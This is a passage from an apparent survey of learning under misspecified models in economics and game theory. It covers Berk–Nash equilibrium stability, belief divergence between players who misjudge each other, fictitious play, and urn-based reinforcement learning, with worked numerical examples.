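A staircase with several flat crossings leaves open which action wins. Fudenberg and colleagues answer part of this question, and without assuming that the models lie on a line. They call an action a uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the only myopic optimum under every belief over the closest models at that action. For a myopic learner this is the same as a strict equilibrium in the sense used so far. (They use "strict" alone for an action that is the only optimum under at least one such belief. The seller's price of 5 is strict in that weaker sense.)

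An action is uniformly stable if play settles on it with probability as close to 1 as one likes when the initial belief puts enough weight on models whose predictions for the action are close enough to those of the closest models. This must hold for every such belief and every optimal policy. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is uniformly strict.

In one direction, they show that a uniformly strict action is the only optimal choice at all beliefs concentrated near its closest models. By the supermartingale method of Frick, Iijima and Ishii, a belief that starts close enough to those models will probably never move far enough away for the learner to switch actions. In the other direction, if another action b is also optimal under one of the closest models, a learner that starts out certain of that model may take b forever, because its belief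 never changes.

Ordinary stability is weaker because it requires convergence only from beliefs near one particular belief, under some optimal policy. A learner who knows that two actions are identical may always take the first, which makes that action stable although it is not uniformly strict. Fudenberg and colleagues show that stable actions are also uniformly strict if, near every closest model, the learner also considers a model under which the action does relatively worse.

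Uniform stability concerns learners who already nearly believe in the equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a learner with quite different beliefs can also reach it if the learner thinks that outcomes do not depend on its actions. In that case, play settles on each uniformly strict equilibrium with positive probability from every full-support prior. In the proof, they repeat a finite sequence of outcomes, with frequencies close to those the equilibrium action would produce, until it outweighs the prior. The sequence may be very unlikely, but it is possible whatever the learner does, because the same outcomes can occur after every action. Since the learner thinks that its actions are irrelevant, it draws the same conclusion from the sequence whichever actions it took. Its belief ends up near the closest models, and uniform stability then gives it a chance of more than one half of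 staying with the equilibrium action for ever.

In one application, a firm chooses an output of 1 or 2 against a new competitor each period. The competitor sees this choice and produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the firm produced 1, and with probability 1/3 if the firm produced 2. The firm mistakenly believes that the competitor doesn't see its choice. It earns a(4.5 − a − y) when it produces a and the competitor produces y. It prefers to produce 1 when it thinks that the competitor produces 2 more than half the time, which is what it observes when it produces 1. Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria, so play can settle on either one from every full-support prior. The firm earns an average of 1.83 per period if it produces 1 and 2.33 if it produces 2.

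The condition on the learner's beliefs matters. In another example, a central bank chooses between a floating currency and a peg to the dollar. It thinks the chance of a speculative attack on a peg is either 10 per cent, the true value, or 90 per cent. The peg is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But with the payoffs in the example, a myopic bank that initially assigns a probability of more than 92 per cent to the higher risk floats the currency for ever, because floating reveals nothing about attacks on a peg and so never changes the bank's beliefs.

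Positive reinforcement can replace the assumption that outcomes seem independent of actions, at least for the highest and lowest actions. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a worker who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 and succeeds with probability 1/12, 1/2 or 9/10. The worker underestimates how much effort matters, believing these probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 plus a personal skill level between −1/4 and 1/4. A worker who makes no effort rarely succeeds and concludes that their skill is −1/4. They then expect the highest effort to succeed only 5 times in 12, too rarely to justify the effort. No effort and the highest effort are both uniformly strict, and play has a positive probability of settling on each of them from every full-support prior. A long run of failures leads to no effort, and a long run of successes leads to the highest effort.

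These results differ in strength, as does the earlier one on robustly attracting sets:

| Result | Initial beliefs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, limit actions | Any prior that is not too thin near a closest model | Play settles on a non-uniform action with probability zero |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, uniform stability | All beliefs close enough to the closest models | Play settles on a uniformly strict action with probability near 1 |
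| Fudenberg and colleagues, outcomes seem independent of actions | Every full-support prior | Each uniformly strict action has a positive, possibly tiny, probability |
| Esponda and colleagues, robust attraction | At least one full-support prior | The frequency converges to the set with positive probability |

None of the four implies that play settles with probability one from a given prior. For the firm with a uniform prior, a random walk argument like the one for payoffs B shows that it does.

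### Eliminating actions

Another method can show that play settles without tracking frequencies at all. Esponda and Pouzo introduced it in 2025 under the name Berk–Nash rationalizability, by analogy with a procedure in game theory that repeatedly removes strategies no reasonable belief could justify. For a set of actions A, let Γ(A) contain every action that is optimal under some belief over the closest models at some mixture of the actions in A:

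Γ(A) = { x : x ∈ F(μ) for some σ ∈ ΔA and some μ ∈ ΔΘ(σ) }.

Suppose we start with the set of all actions and apply Γ repeatedly until it eliminates no more of them. Esponda and Pouzo report that, with probability one, every action the learner takes infinitely often is in the remaining set. If there are finitely many actions and only one remains, play must settle on it.

In the buyer's case this takes three rounds. The goods the buyer has bought are worth between 0.65 and 1.1 on average, whatever mixture of prices it has offered. Half that value is between 0.325 and 0.55, so only prices from 0.3 to 0.6 remain. Goods bought at those prices are worth between 0.75 and 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.4 and 0.5. Goods bought at those two prices are worth between 0.8 and 0.85, which leaves only 0.4. The buyer therefore settles on 0.4 from any full-support prior.

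The method is similar to the elimination of models by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, but it does not require the learner's choices to vary continuously with its belief. It gives no information if several actions support themselves or one another. In the case with three attracting models, all three actions survive. Under payoffs A, both actions survive, although play never settles on either.

### Patience and experimentation

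Patience can help a learner reach an equilibrium or keep it from settling on one. It does not prevent play from settling on a uniformly strict equilibrium. Near such an equilibrium, the same action is best by a clear margin under every belief that fits the data, so even a patient learner expects to gain less from an experiment than it would lose by running it.

Patience helps most in bandit problems, where the learner thinks that the outcomes of one action reveal nothing about the others. A myopic learner, even one with a correct model, may never try an action that looks poor at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient learner has a positive probability of settling on any pure equilibrium that is strict in their weaker sense and satisfies weak identification. Such a learner tries the alternatives and, with positive probability, gets disappointing results from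 them.

A misspecified learner, however, may abandon the best action even if it is extremely patient. Suppose that a safe action always yields 0.4, while a risky one yields 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The learner thinks that the risky action yields 1 with probability 1/4 or 3/4. Both models fit equally well, so the log odds between them follow a random walk without drift while the learner takes the risky action. They eventually pass any bound in favour of 1/4, and the learner switches to the safe action. It then receives no more evidence about the risky action and never goes back. A more patient learner needs a longer run of bad luck before it switches, but it too ends up with 0.4 per period instead of an average of 0.5. If it had the correct model, its chance of settling on the worse action would tend to zero as its patience grew. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally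 that a learner in a bandit problem takes an action only finitely often if, under one of its closest models, that action yields less than some other action yields under every model.

Experimentation can also prevent play from settling, as it does for the patient learner in the matching problem with two models. For a myopic learner in that problem, playing safe is a uniform equilibrium, because it reveals nothing and an evenly divided belief justifies it. But it is not uniformly strict, because a learner certain of either model would rather try to match the state.

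## Can a small mistake about other players make the correct belief unstable?

When two people learn from the same results, each one's data depend partly on what the other does. A player who misjudges the other's behaviour will blame the wrong cause for a surprising result, and may learn the wrong thing about the world. Murooka and Yamamoto show that a tiny error can become a large one this way. In their main example, beliefs settle near the truth if both players know about the error, but have zero probability of doing so if neither does.

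### Equilibrium with several players

Berk–Nash equilibrium extends to games with little change. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, each player has their own set of models, and the closest models are those that best fit the data everyone's strategies jointly produce. In equilibrium, each player has one belief over their closest models that makes every action they use a best reply to what the others really do. As with a single learner, if play converges, the limit must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, or a generalised one if there are no payoff shocks.

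This definition assumes that players are right about how often the others take each action, for example because they can watch them. Murooka and Yamamoto study players who can't watch each other and have to work out what the other will do. Both see a public signal

y = Q(x₁, x₂, a, θ*) + ε,

where x₁ and x₂ are their actions, θ* is the true value of an unknown state θ, and ε is standard normal noise. Player i does not try to learn the parameter a, because they are already certain that it equals A_i, which may be wrong. In each period the players are myopic. Each computes the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game under their current beliefs, plays their part in it, sees y and updates their belief about θ.

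Let x̂_j be the action that player i expects from player j. At a steady state, where beliefs can stay put, each player i is certain of some state θ_i, and two conditions hold:

- x_i is a best reply to x̂_j if the parameter is A_i and the state is θ_i.
- θ_i minimises | Q(x_i, x̂_j, A_i, θ) − Q(x₁, x₂, a, θ*) |, the gap between the average signal that player i expects and the true average.

If players predict each other correctly, x̂_j equals x_j and the steady state is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, player i interprets the signal as if the other player had chosen x̂_j, although x_j produced it.

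### An environmental game

Two producers share an environment whose quality is

y = a − θ(x₁ + x₂) + ε.

Here x_i is player i's production, between 0 and 1, and θ is the damage each unit does. Player i earns y + x_i − x_i²/2. Both players start with a uniform prior over θ between 0.7 and 0.9, and its true value is 0.8. A player whose average estimate of θ is m_i produces 1 − m_i, whatever the other player does. With correct beliefs, each produces 0.2, and average quality is a − 0.32. In their 2025 paper, Murooka and Yamamoto reinterpret the same equations as a joint project in which x_i is how much player i shirks.

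Player 1 knows a, but player 2 is slightly too optimistic and believes it is a + δ. Suppose first that this disagreement is common knowledge: both know about it, know that the other knows, and so on. Player 1 then learns that θ is 0.8. Player 2 predicts production correctly but finds quality disappointing, and blames this on θ. The state that fits player 2's data best is

0.8 + δ/(x₁ + x₂).

For δ = 0.01, player 2 comes to believe that θ is about 0.827 and produces 0.173 instead of 0.2. This lowers player 2's payoff by less than 0.001 per period and raises player 1's by 0.021, because the environment is cleaner. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that beliefs converge to this steady state with probability one. Player 1 learns the truth in any case, so only player 2's belief has to be tracked, and the earlier result about a single learner whose models form an interval also applies here. As δ shrinks,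 player 2's limiting belief approaches the truth.

Now suppose neither player realises they disagree. Player 1 thinks player 2 also believes a, and player 2 thinks player 1 also believes a + δ. Since both see the same signals, each assumes the other has the same estimate of θ. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to produce 1 − m₁, but player 2 produces 1 − m₂.

There is still a steady state near the truth. For δ = 0.01 it has m₁ ≈ 0.817 and m₂ ≈ 0.810, so the player who is right about a is further from the true θ. But Murooka and Yamamoto prove that, for any small enough δ above zero, beliefs converge to this steady state with probability zero. Instead they converge to opposite ends of the interval, with one player becoming certain that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

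### How the gap widens

The feedback occurs even without an error about a, as long as the players' estimates differ. Suppose δ = 0, m₁ = 0.81 and m₂ = 0.79. Player 1 thinks that player 2's estimate is also 0.81, and player 2 thinks that player 1's is also 0.79, so each is off by 0.02.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of θ | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Own production | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Total production the player expects | 0.38 | 0.42 |
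| Average quality the player expects | a − 0.308 | a − 0.332 |
| True average quality | a − 0.320 | a − 0.320 |
| State that fits this best | 0.842 | 0.762 |

Player 1 underestimates total production, finds the environment dirtier than expected and concludes that each unit does more damage. Player 2 overestimates production, finds the environment cleaner than expected and concludes that each unit does less damage. Their current beliefs are 0.02 apart, but the states suggested by the evidence are 0.08 apart. As the beliefs move towards those states, the players' predictions of each other get worse, which pushes the beliefs further apart.

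For δ = 0, the state that fits player 1's data best is

θ₁(m₁, m₂) = 0.8 × (2 − m₁ − m₂) ÷ [2(1 − m₁)].

At the truth, its derivative is 2 with respect to m₁ and −2 with respect to m₂. The same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged. On the slow clock each estimate moves towards its best-fitting state, so small deviations u₁ and u₂ from 0.8 follow

u̇₁ = u₁ − 2u₂ and u̇₂ = −2u₁ + u₂.

Adding the equations shows that the average deviation shrinks at rate 1. Subtracting them shows that the gap u₁ − u₂ grows at rate 3. In calendar time the gap grows like t³, so it increases eightfold whenever the number of periods doubles. Without noise, a gap of 0.0001 after 10,000 periods would grow to about 0.05 by period 80,000.

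### Why sharing an error is safer than disagreeing

If the players agree about a, their estimates never differ, because they start with the same prior and interpret the same signals in the same way. Both estimates return to the steady state, as in the earlier example of two variables that receive equal shocks.

This holds even if they agree on a wrong value, as long as the error is small. If both believe a + 0.01, their estimates both converge to about 0.829. Correcting only one of them, without telling either about the difference, would make their beliefs diverge.

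When the players disagree, the same shock affects their estimates differently. At the steady state for δ = 0.01, a shock moves player 2's estimate about 0.96 times as far as player 1's, but beliefs would stay on the path back to the steady state only if this ratio were about 1.01. The noise therefore keeps pushing beliefs off that path, and by the non-convergence theorem described earlier, they converge to the steady state with probability zero.

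Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) show that instability can arise even when the players are partly aware of their disagreement. They consider a player who thinks that the other's value of a lies a fraction γ of the way from the other's true view to the player's own. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate agreement the false-consensus effect. When the players disagree slightly about a, any γ above zero keeps beliefs from converging to the steady state near the truth, apart from exceptional pairs of values.

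One player's mistake is also enough to cause instability. If player 1 is fully rational and knows exactly how player 2 thinks, player 1 learns the truth, but player 2's belief still drifts away from the steady state near the truth. It drifts more slowly than when both players make the mistake, because player 1's belief no longer moves in the opposite direction. Player 2's deviation only doubles when the number of periods doubles.

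A difference in initial beliefs about θ can have a similar effect. If both players know a but wrongly assume that they share a prior, their beliefs move to opposite ends of the interval with positive probability. Murooka and Yamamoto do not rule out that the players sometimes learn the truth, because the noise no longer keeps pushing their beliefs away from the path that leads to it.

The limits at the ends of the interval are less convincing as predictions. A player who is certain that θ is 0.9 produces 0.1, expects the other to do the same and expects an average quality of a − 0.18. But the other player produces 0.3, so average quality is a − 0.32. Over 1,000 periods the noise in the average is about 0.03, so the player would easily notice a shortfall of 0.14. The player's best-fitting state would be 1.6, far outside the interval. Murooka and Yamamoto acknowledge that such players might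 realise their models are wrong and revise them, and they put more weight on the finding that beliefs don't stay near the truth than on where beliefs end up.

### When a small disagreement is enough

The table above suggests a general test: if two players' beliefs differ slightly, do the states that fit their data best differ by more? Let x_i′ be the change in player i's equilibrium action per unit of θ when both players' beliefs about θ rise together. At the correct belief, with both players right about a, the ratio of the second difference to the first is

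R = − [ (∂Q/∂x₁) x₁′ + (∂Q/∂x₂) x₂′ ] ÷ (∂Q/∂θ).

Murooka and Yamamoto's condition for fragility is R > 1. The denominator of R is the direct effect of the state on the signal, and the bracketed term is the effect of beliefs about the state, through the players' actions. For R to exceed 1, the two effects must have opposite signs, and the effect of beliefs must be larger in absolute value. The theorem also requires the average signal to be linear in θ and equilibrium actions to vary smoothly with beliefs.

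If the players are unaware of any difference between them, the gap scales like t^(R−1). In the environmental game, more damage per unit lowers quality, but players who believe the damage is greater produce less, which raises quality. In this game, R = θ*/(1 − θ*), which exceeds 1 only if θ* is above one half. For example, with θ* = 0.4, a small unnoticed disagreement would leave a steady state near the truth that attracts nearby beliefs.

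In a variant with θ* = 0.55, the players destabilise each other. Either player's belief would return to the steady state after a small disturbance if the other's were fixed, but when both adjust, their beliefs move apart.

Murooka and Yamamoto give several other games that meet the condition. In one, two colleagues choose efforts x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, output is

y = a − θ[1/(x₁ + x₂) − 1/2] + ε,

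and effort costs x_i²/8. A higher θ lowers output, but it also raises the return to effort, so a player who believes in a higher θ works harder. The player then expects the colleague to work equally hard, is disappointed by the output and raises their estimate of θ further. In another game, two rivals choose efforts and see player 2's relative performance, θ(x₂ − x₁ + a) plus noise, where a is player 2's advantage.

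The third is Cournot competition, in which two firms choose quantities and the price is a − θ(x₁ + x₂) plus noise. If both firms have the same cost function c, differentiating the equilibrium condition gives

R = 3θ* ÷ (3θ* + c″),

where c″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output. R therefore exceeds 1 only if marginal cost falls as a firm produces more. Even then, the gap may grow slowly.

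| Game | R | Growth of the gap when the number of periods doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, θ* = 0.8 | 4 | 8 times |
| Environment, θ* = 0.55 | 1.22 | 1.17 times |
| Rivals, θ* = 0.5 and a = 2 | 3 | 4 times |
| Colleagues, θ* = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.53 times |
| Cournot, c″ = −θ*/2 | 1.2 | 1.15 times |

A small change to the production function can reverse the result. Suppose the colleagues' output is a + (1 − θ)(x₁ + x₂) plus noise. A higher θ still lowers output, but now it also lowers the return to effort. A player who becomes too pessimistic works less and expects the colleague to work less too. The colleague works harder than expected, so output is higher than the player predicted and the player becomes less pessimistic. Murooka and Yamamoto report that beliefs here converge with probability one from any initial prior, even though the players are still unaware of their disagreement.

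### Do small changes in information have small effects?

These results seem to conflict with a 2017 theorem by Chen, Di Tillio, Faingold and Xiong. Under this theorem, a small change in what players believe, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, has only a small effect on equilibrium in a one-period game. The error in the environmental game is small in the theorem's sense.

Murooka and Yamamoto reply that the theorem still holds in their model because it concerns strategies, the rules that turn a player's belief into an action. A small change in δ changes these rules only slightly. But it can still greatly change the beliefs players hold after infinitely many periods, because each period's small misprediction affects the next period's belief.

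Over any fixed number of periods, a small enough error has a small effect. The discontinuity appears only in the limit, as the number of periods goes to infinity. When θ* = 0.8, however, the gap grows like t³, so an error a thousand times smaller takes only about ten times as long to produce the same gap.

The environmental game also shows that errors about other players can matter even when they have no direct effect on actions. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Impact of higher-order uncertainty* gives a condition under which each further level of beliefs about beliefs matters exponentially less. In the environmental game, a player's best production does not depend on the other player, so for a given belief about θ, beliefs about beliefs have no effect on production. A player's view of the other matters only when the player interprets the signal.

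In 2020, Frick, Iijima and Ishii found a different kind of fragility in a model where people learn mainly by watching what others do. If people misjudge even slightly how others interpret information, the only steady state can be far from the truth. That result depends on each person receiving just one signal of their own. If they receive a new signal every period, a small error moves the steady states only a little. Murooka and Yamamoto's players also receive a new signal every period, and with a small error their model still has a steady state near the truth, but it is unstable.

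### Overconfident players who understand each other

Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, study two players whose mistakes also reinforce each other but whose beliefs can still settle near the truth. Each player overestimates their own ability, and each knows how able the other thinks they are. Everyone can see all past efforts and payoffs, and each player learns about the other's ability as well as about a common fundamental φ, such as the quality of a joint project. In one of their examples, player i's average payoff is

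(e_i + k e_j)φ + a_i + λ e_i e_j − c e_i²,

where e_i and e_j are the players' efforts and a_i is player i's ability. A player who overestimates their ability gets disappointing results and blames the project. If the true fundamental is Φ and the player overestimates their ability by Δ, the value of φ that fits best is

Φ − Δ/(e_i + k e_j).

As with the overconfident worker in the previous section, a worse opinion of the project lowers effort, which worsens the opinion further. Here, when one player reduces effort, the other does too, and both become more pessimistic.

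Suppose k, λ, c and Φ all equal 1, Δ is 0.3 for both players, and efforts must be between 0.5 and 2. With correct beliefs, both players would choose an effort of 1. If both efforts stayed at 1, each player would come to believe that φ is 0.85. If only one player adjusts their effort, that player's estimate falls to about 0.844, and if both adjust, both estimates fall to about 0.816.

The feedback makes the error larger but dies out, because near this equilibrium, lowering both players' estimates by 0.01 lowers the best-fitting value by only about 0.002. The players also see each other's efforts, so they don't mistake an unexpected effort for evidence about the project. As Δ shrinks to zero, the equilibrium estimate approaches the truth.

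Feedback between players can also reduce the error. In another example, two overconfident investment firms underestimate a growing industry, and each firm's return to investing falls when the other invests more. When one firm cuts back, the other firm invests more. That second firm's returns then depend more on the industry, so it underestimates the industry less.

Ba and Gindin prove convergence to a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold. The first is that the equilibrium is unique, which is true when the overconfidence is small enough. The second is that the players' influences on each other's learning either both reinforce the error or both limit it. If one influence reinforces the error and the other limits it, one player's adjustments could disrupt the other's learning and make beliefs oscillate.

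Their model differs from the environmental game in what players know about each other, but also in its payoffs and in letting players see efforts. Comparing the two versions of the environmental game better isolates the effect of that knowledge. Both versions have the same payoffs and the same error about a, and players can't see each other's actions in either, but beliefs settle near the truth only when the players know that they disagree.

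## Do other ways of learning a game make the same equilibria stable?

In the environmental game, players learn about a hidden state from a shared signal. In much of the older work on learning in games, players know their own payoffs, watch what the others do and try to predict their next actions. The best-known rule is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. As in the example from the first section, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, but here the counts start from some initial weights.

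Fudenberg and Kreps point out that a Bayesian would follow this rule if they believed that the opponent draws every action from the same unknown mixed strategy. This belief is usually false because the opponent is learning too. A player who follows the rule is therefore a misspecified learner, and the closest model is the opponent's action frequency.

### Two players who want to match

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Let p and q be the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 have chosen A. Player 1 chooses A if q is above 1/2, and player 2 chooses A if p is above 1/2.

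| Past frequencies | Next choices of players 1 and 2 | (p, q) moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Both above 1/2 | A, A | (1, 1) |
| Both below 1/2 | B, B | (0, 0) |
| p above 1/2, q below | B, A | (0, 1) |
| p below 1/2, q above | A, B | (1, 0) |

The two pure equilibria are attracting. They are also strict Nash equilibria, meaning that a player who switched alone would get a lower payoff. Fudenberg and Kreps note that once players using fictitious play choose a strict equilibrium, they repeat it forever, because each repetition makes the same choices look better. The players' actions therefore settle, as well as the frequencies of those actions.

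In the last two rows of the table, p + q − 1 shrinks like e^(−s) on the slow clock but keeps its sign. Suppose p starts above 1/2 and q starts below it. If p + q > 1, q reaches 1/2 while p is still above it, and both players then choose A. If p + q < 1, both end up choosing B. If p + q = 1, p and q reach 1/2 together. This point is the game's mixed equilibrium, and a solution can stay there. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, which attracts along the line p + q = 1, while solutions that start elsewhere end up at a pure equilibrium.

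A saddle of this kind is not repelling. If the players are at (1/2, 1/2) and choose B and A once more, the frequencies move slightly along the line p + q = 1, and from there a solution can return to the centre and stay. If the equilibrium were repelling, suitable small pushes towards any available pair of actions, including B and A, would make all solutions leave.

### Miscoordinating for ever

Actual players can also end up at the saddle. Let a be B's lead over A in player 1's tally, and b be A's lead over B in player 2's tally. If both leads are positive, player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A, which lowers each lead by one. Suppose a = 2.4 and b = 2.7. After three rounds the leads are −0.6 and −0.3, so both players switch, which raises the leads to 0.4 and 0.7. They then switch back, and continue to alternate forever. This is the alternation from the first section with one player's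 actions relabelled, so both frequencies tend to 1/2, although the players never choose the same action in the same round.

If a is 1.4 instead, player 1 switches one round before player 2 would, both choose A, and they match from then on. The players miscoordinate forever whenever both leads start between the same consecutive whole numbers. Many initial weights satisfy this condition, although the differential inclusion leads to the saddle only from points on a line.

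The example is more sensitive to payoffs. Suppose matching on A pays 1.15 instead of 1. A player then prefers A if the opponent has chosen it more than 1/2.15 of the time, or about 47 per cent. Alternation cannot last, because it brings both frequencies towards 50 per cent, where both players prefer A. If player 1 starts with weights of 1 on A and 1.5 on B, and player 2 with the reverse, they fail to match for five rounds and then choose A for ever. Fudenberg and Kreps report that for almost all payoffs in games with two players and two actions, the players' choices become uncorrelated in the long run. They conjecture that correlation is more robust in larger games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players using fictitious play almost never make the same choice in the long run for most initial weights, although each uses all three actions equally often.

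Fudenberg and Kreps also consider a third player who watches the first two. This player would expect them to match half the time based on their separate frequencies, but never based on the joint record. Partly for this reason, they argue that convergence of frequencies is not enough to show that players have learned a mixed equilibrium. They propose a stricter standard, which requires the probabilities with which players intend to choose their actions to converge.

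### Random payoff shocks

Fictitious players who maximise exactly hardly ever randomise, so their intended behaviour cannot converge to a mixture. Small random shocks to payoffs solve this problem. Suppose that in each round each player privately receives a bonus for choosing A, drawn evenly from −s to s and independent of the other player's bonus. Near the mixed equilibrium, player 1 then chooses A with probability 1/2 + (q − 1/2)/s. Writing u = p − 1/2 and v = q − 1/2, the average motion is

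u̇ = v/s − u and v̇ = u/s − v.

The sum u + v grows at rate 1/s − 1, and the difference u − v shrinks at rate 1/s + 1. If s is below 1, the mixed equilibrium is still a saddle, but the players' independent shocks now keep pushing the frequencies off the line that leads to it. By Pemantle's theorem, the frequencies therefore converge to it with probability zero. The players end up matching; with s = 1/2, for example, once both frequencies of A exceed 3/4, no bonus is large enough to make either player choose B. If s is above 1, the sum shrinks too, and the mixed equilibrium becomes attracting.

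### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. There is no pure equilibrium, and in the only mixed one each player chooses each action half the time. Player 1 now chases player 2's past choices and player 2 runs away from player 1's, so the frequencies circle the equilibrium. They also approach it. Let

V = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|,

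which is the sum of the payoffs the two players expect from their best responses. If both frequencies are above 1/2, player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, so 2p − 1 rises at rate 2(1 − p) and 2q − 1 falls at rate 2q. The sum changes at rate 2 − 2p − 2q, which is exactly −V. The other cases give the same answer, so V falls like e^(−s) from every starting point.

The mixed equilibrium is therefore globally attracting, and the action frequencies converge to it by the argument that Esponda and colleagues use for a single learner. The actions themselves keep changing forever. Fudenberg and Kreps prove that if payoffs have private random shocks, the choice probabilities also converge, with probability one, in every game where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed.

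Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. When the set contains more than one point, Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that the frequencies may never settle on any of them. In one of Moon's examples, player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts:

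| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Safe column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Without the safe column, this game is of the same type as matching pennies. With it, player 2 always chooses the safe column in equilibrium, and player 1 may choose row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the frequency of row 1 is strictly inside this range, player 2 chooses the safe column. The safe column pays player 1 the same in either row, so player 1 has no reason to change rows. If row 1 is ahead, player 1 keeps choosing it until its frequency exceeds 3/4. Player 2 then switches to column 2 for a few rounds, which puts row 2 ahead, and player 1 chooses row 2 until the frequency of row 1 falls below 1/4.

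The frequency of row 1 therefore moves back and forth across the range forever. Each crossing roughly triples the number of rounds played. On the way down, for example, player 1 chooses only row 2, so the count of row 1 stays fixed while its share falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The frequency cannot settle at an edge either. To stay near 3/4, player 1 would have to keep using both rows, so the rows' total payoffs would have to stay close. But near 3/4 player 2 plays only the safe column and column 2, and each play of column 2 adds only to row 2's total.

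Moon proves that player 1's frequencies cannot converge under any tie-breaking rule if three conditions hold: player 1's equilibrium strategies all use every action and fill a region of positive size among the possible strategies; neither player has a strictly dominated action; and player 1's initial frequencies lie outside the equilibrium set. Player 2's frequencies do converge here, since the safe column's share tends to 1. For player 1, the equilibrium set is attracting, but no single strategy in it is.

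### Repeating what has paid

Reinforcement learning needs less information than fictitious play. Players see their own payoffs but need not know what the others did or even what game they are playing. In Posch (1994), *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, each player has an urn with one type of ball for each action. The player draws a ball, takes that action, returns the ball and adds as many balls of the same type as the payoff, which must be positive. If x is the probability of drawing A and the urn holds N balls, the average change in x in one round is about

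x(1 − x)(average payoff of A − average payoff of B) / N.

Without the division by N, this is the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common. The factor x(1 − x) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so every pure profile (one pure action for each player) is a resting point. This includes profiles where both players would gain by switching.

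Posch studies games with two players and two actions each, excluding cases with payoff ties, and rescales the urns so that they hold n balls in round n. If the game has a strict Nash equilibrium, the players' choice probabilities converge to a pure profile with probability one, and they converge to each strict equilibrium with positive probability. If it has no strict equilibrium, as in matching pennies, the probabilities circle the mixed equilibrium forever with positive probability. Unlike in fictitious play, the average motion doesn't bring them closer to it. In matching pennies with payoffs of 2 for winning and 1 for losing, the average motion keeps x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant, where x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing A.

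The circling is extremely slow. Near the equilibrium, one round trip takes 4π ≈ 12.6 units of slow time, during which the number of rounds played grows by a factor of about 287,000. Posch points out that we can't expect the time averages to converge either, because the cycles lengthen exponentially.

### Can a player get stuck on the worse action?

Posch's convergence result leaves open whether players can end up at a pure profile that is not an equilibrium. The theorems about noise do not rule this out, because the noise vanishes at pure profiles. Posch conjectured that players would reach only strict equilibria. Hopkins and Posch report a later result that whether players can end up at a non-equilibrium pure profile depends on how the urn is rescaled.

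A version of their example has a good action that always pays 4 and a poor one that always pays 2. In the rescaled urn, drawing the poor action in round n multiplies the chance of the good one by n/(n + 2). If a player starts with even chances and keeps drawing the poor action, the chance of the good one in round n is

1/(n(n + 1)),

that is, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These chances have a finite sum, so the player may never draw the good action at all. The probability of this is about 30 per cent. Posch's conjecture is therefore false when payoffs are this large relative to the growth of the urn.

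Without rescaling, if a player starts with one ball of each type and keeps drawing the poor action, the chance of drawing the good one is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/4, 1/6 and so on. The sum of these chances is infinite, so the player is certain to draw the good action eventually, and infinitely often after that. The chance of not drawing it in the first hundred rounds is about 6 per cent.

To rule out convergence to the poor action, one also has to show that the good action's probability x cannot tend to zero while the player keeps trying it. Hopkins and Posch look at 1/x. If the urn contains g balls for the good action, the average change in 1/x in one round is

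(1 − x)(8 − 2g) / [g(g + 4)].

This is negative once g exceeds 4. A player who started with one ball reaches that point after drawing the good action once. From then on, 1/x is a nonnegative supermartingale, so it converges to a finite number and x cannot tend to zero. The same argument works near any pure profile that is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one player has an unused action with a payoff that is higher by a clear margin.

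Mixed equilibria are easier to rule out, because players at a mixed equilibrium keep drawing several actions at random. Hopkins and Posch use a 1998 theorem by Odile Brandière that requires noise only in unstable directions. They conclude that, without rescaling, the choice probabilities converge with probability zero to any pure profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games, the same holds for any Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator dynamics. With more players, this second result uses an adjusted version of the dynamics, because players who earn more have fuller urns and change their behaviour more slowly.

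In the matching game, with payoffs of 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, the players' choice probabilities therefore converge to both choosing A or both choosing B. But the players never settle on one action. Near the equilibrium where both choose A, each urn gains about two balls a round, so the chance of drawing B falls too slowly for those draws to stop. The number of times a player chooses B in n rounds grows roughly in proportion to √n, so its share of all rounds tends to zero.

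Hopkins and Posch cite a proof by Alan Beggs that, in matching pennies with constant-sum payoffs, the choice probabilities converge to the mixed equilibrium when players do not rescale their urns. The result therefore depends on both the size and the direction of the players' steps.

### Exponential weights

In fictitious play and the urn scheme, each new round matters less than the last. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) studies players who instead learn at a fixed rate η. After each round, a player sees what the others did and multiplies the weight of each action by e^(η × payoff), where the payoff is what that action would have earned. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

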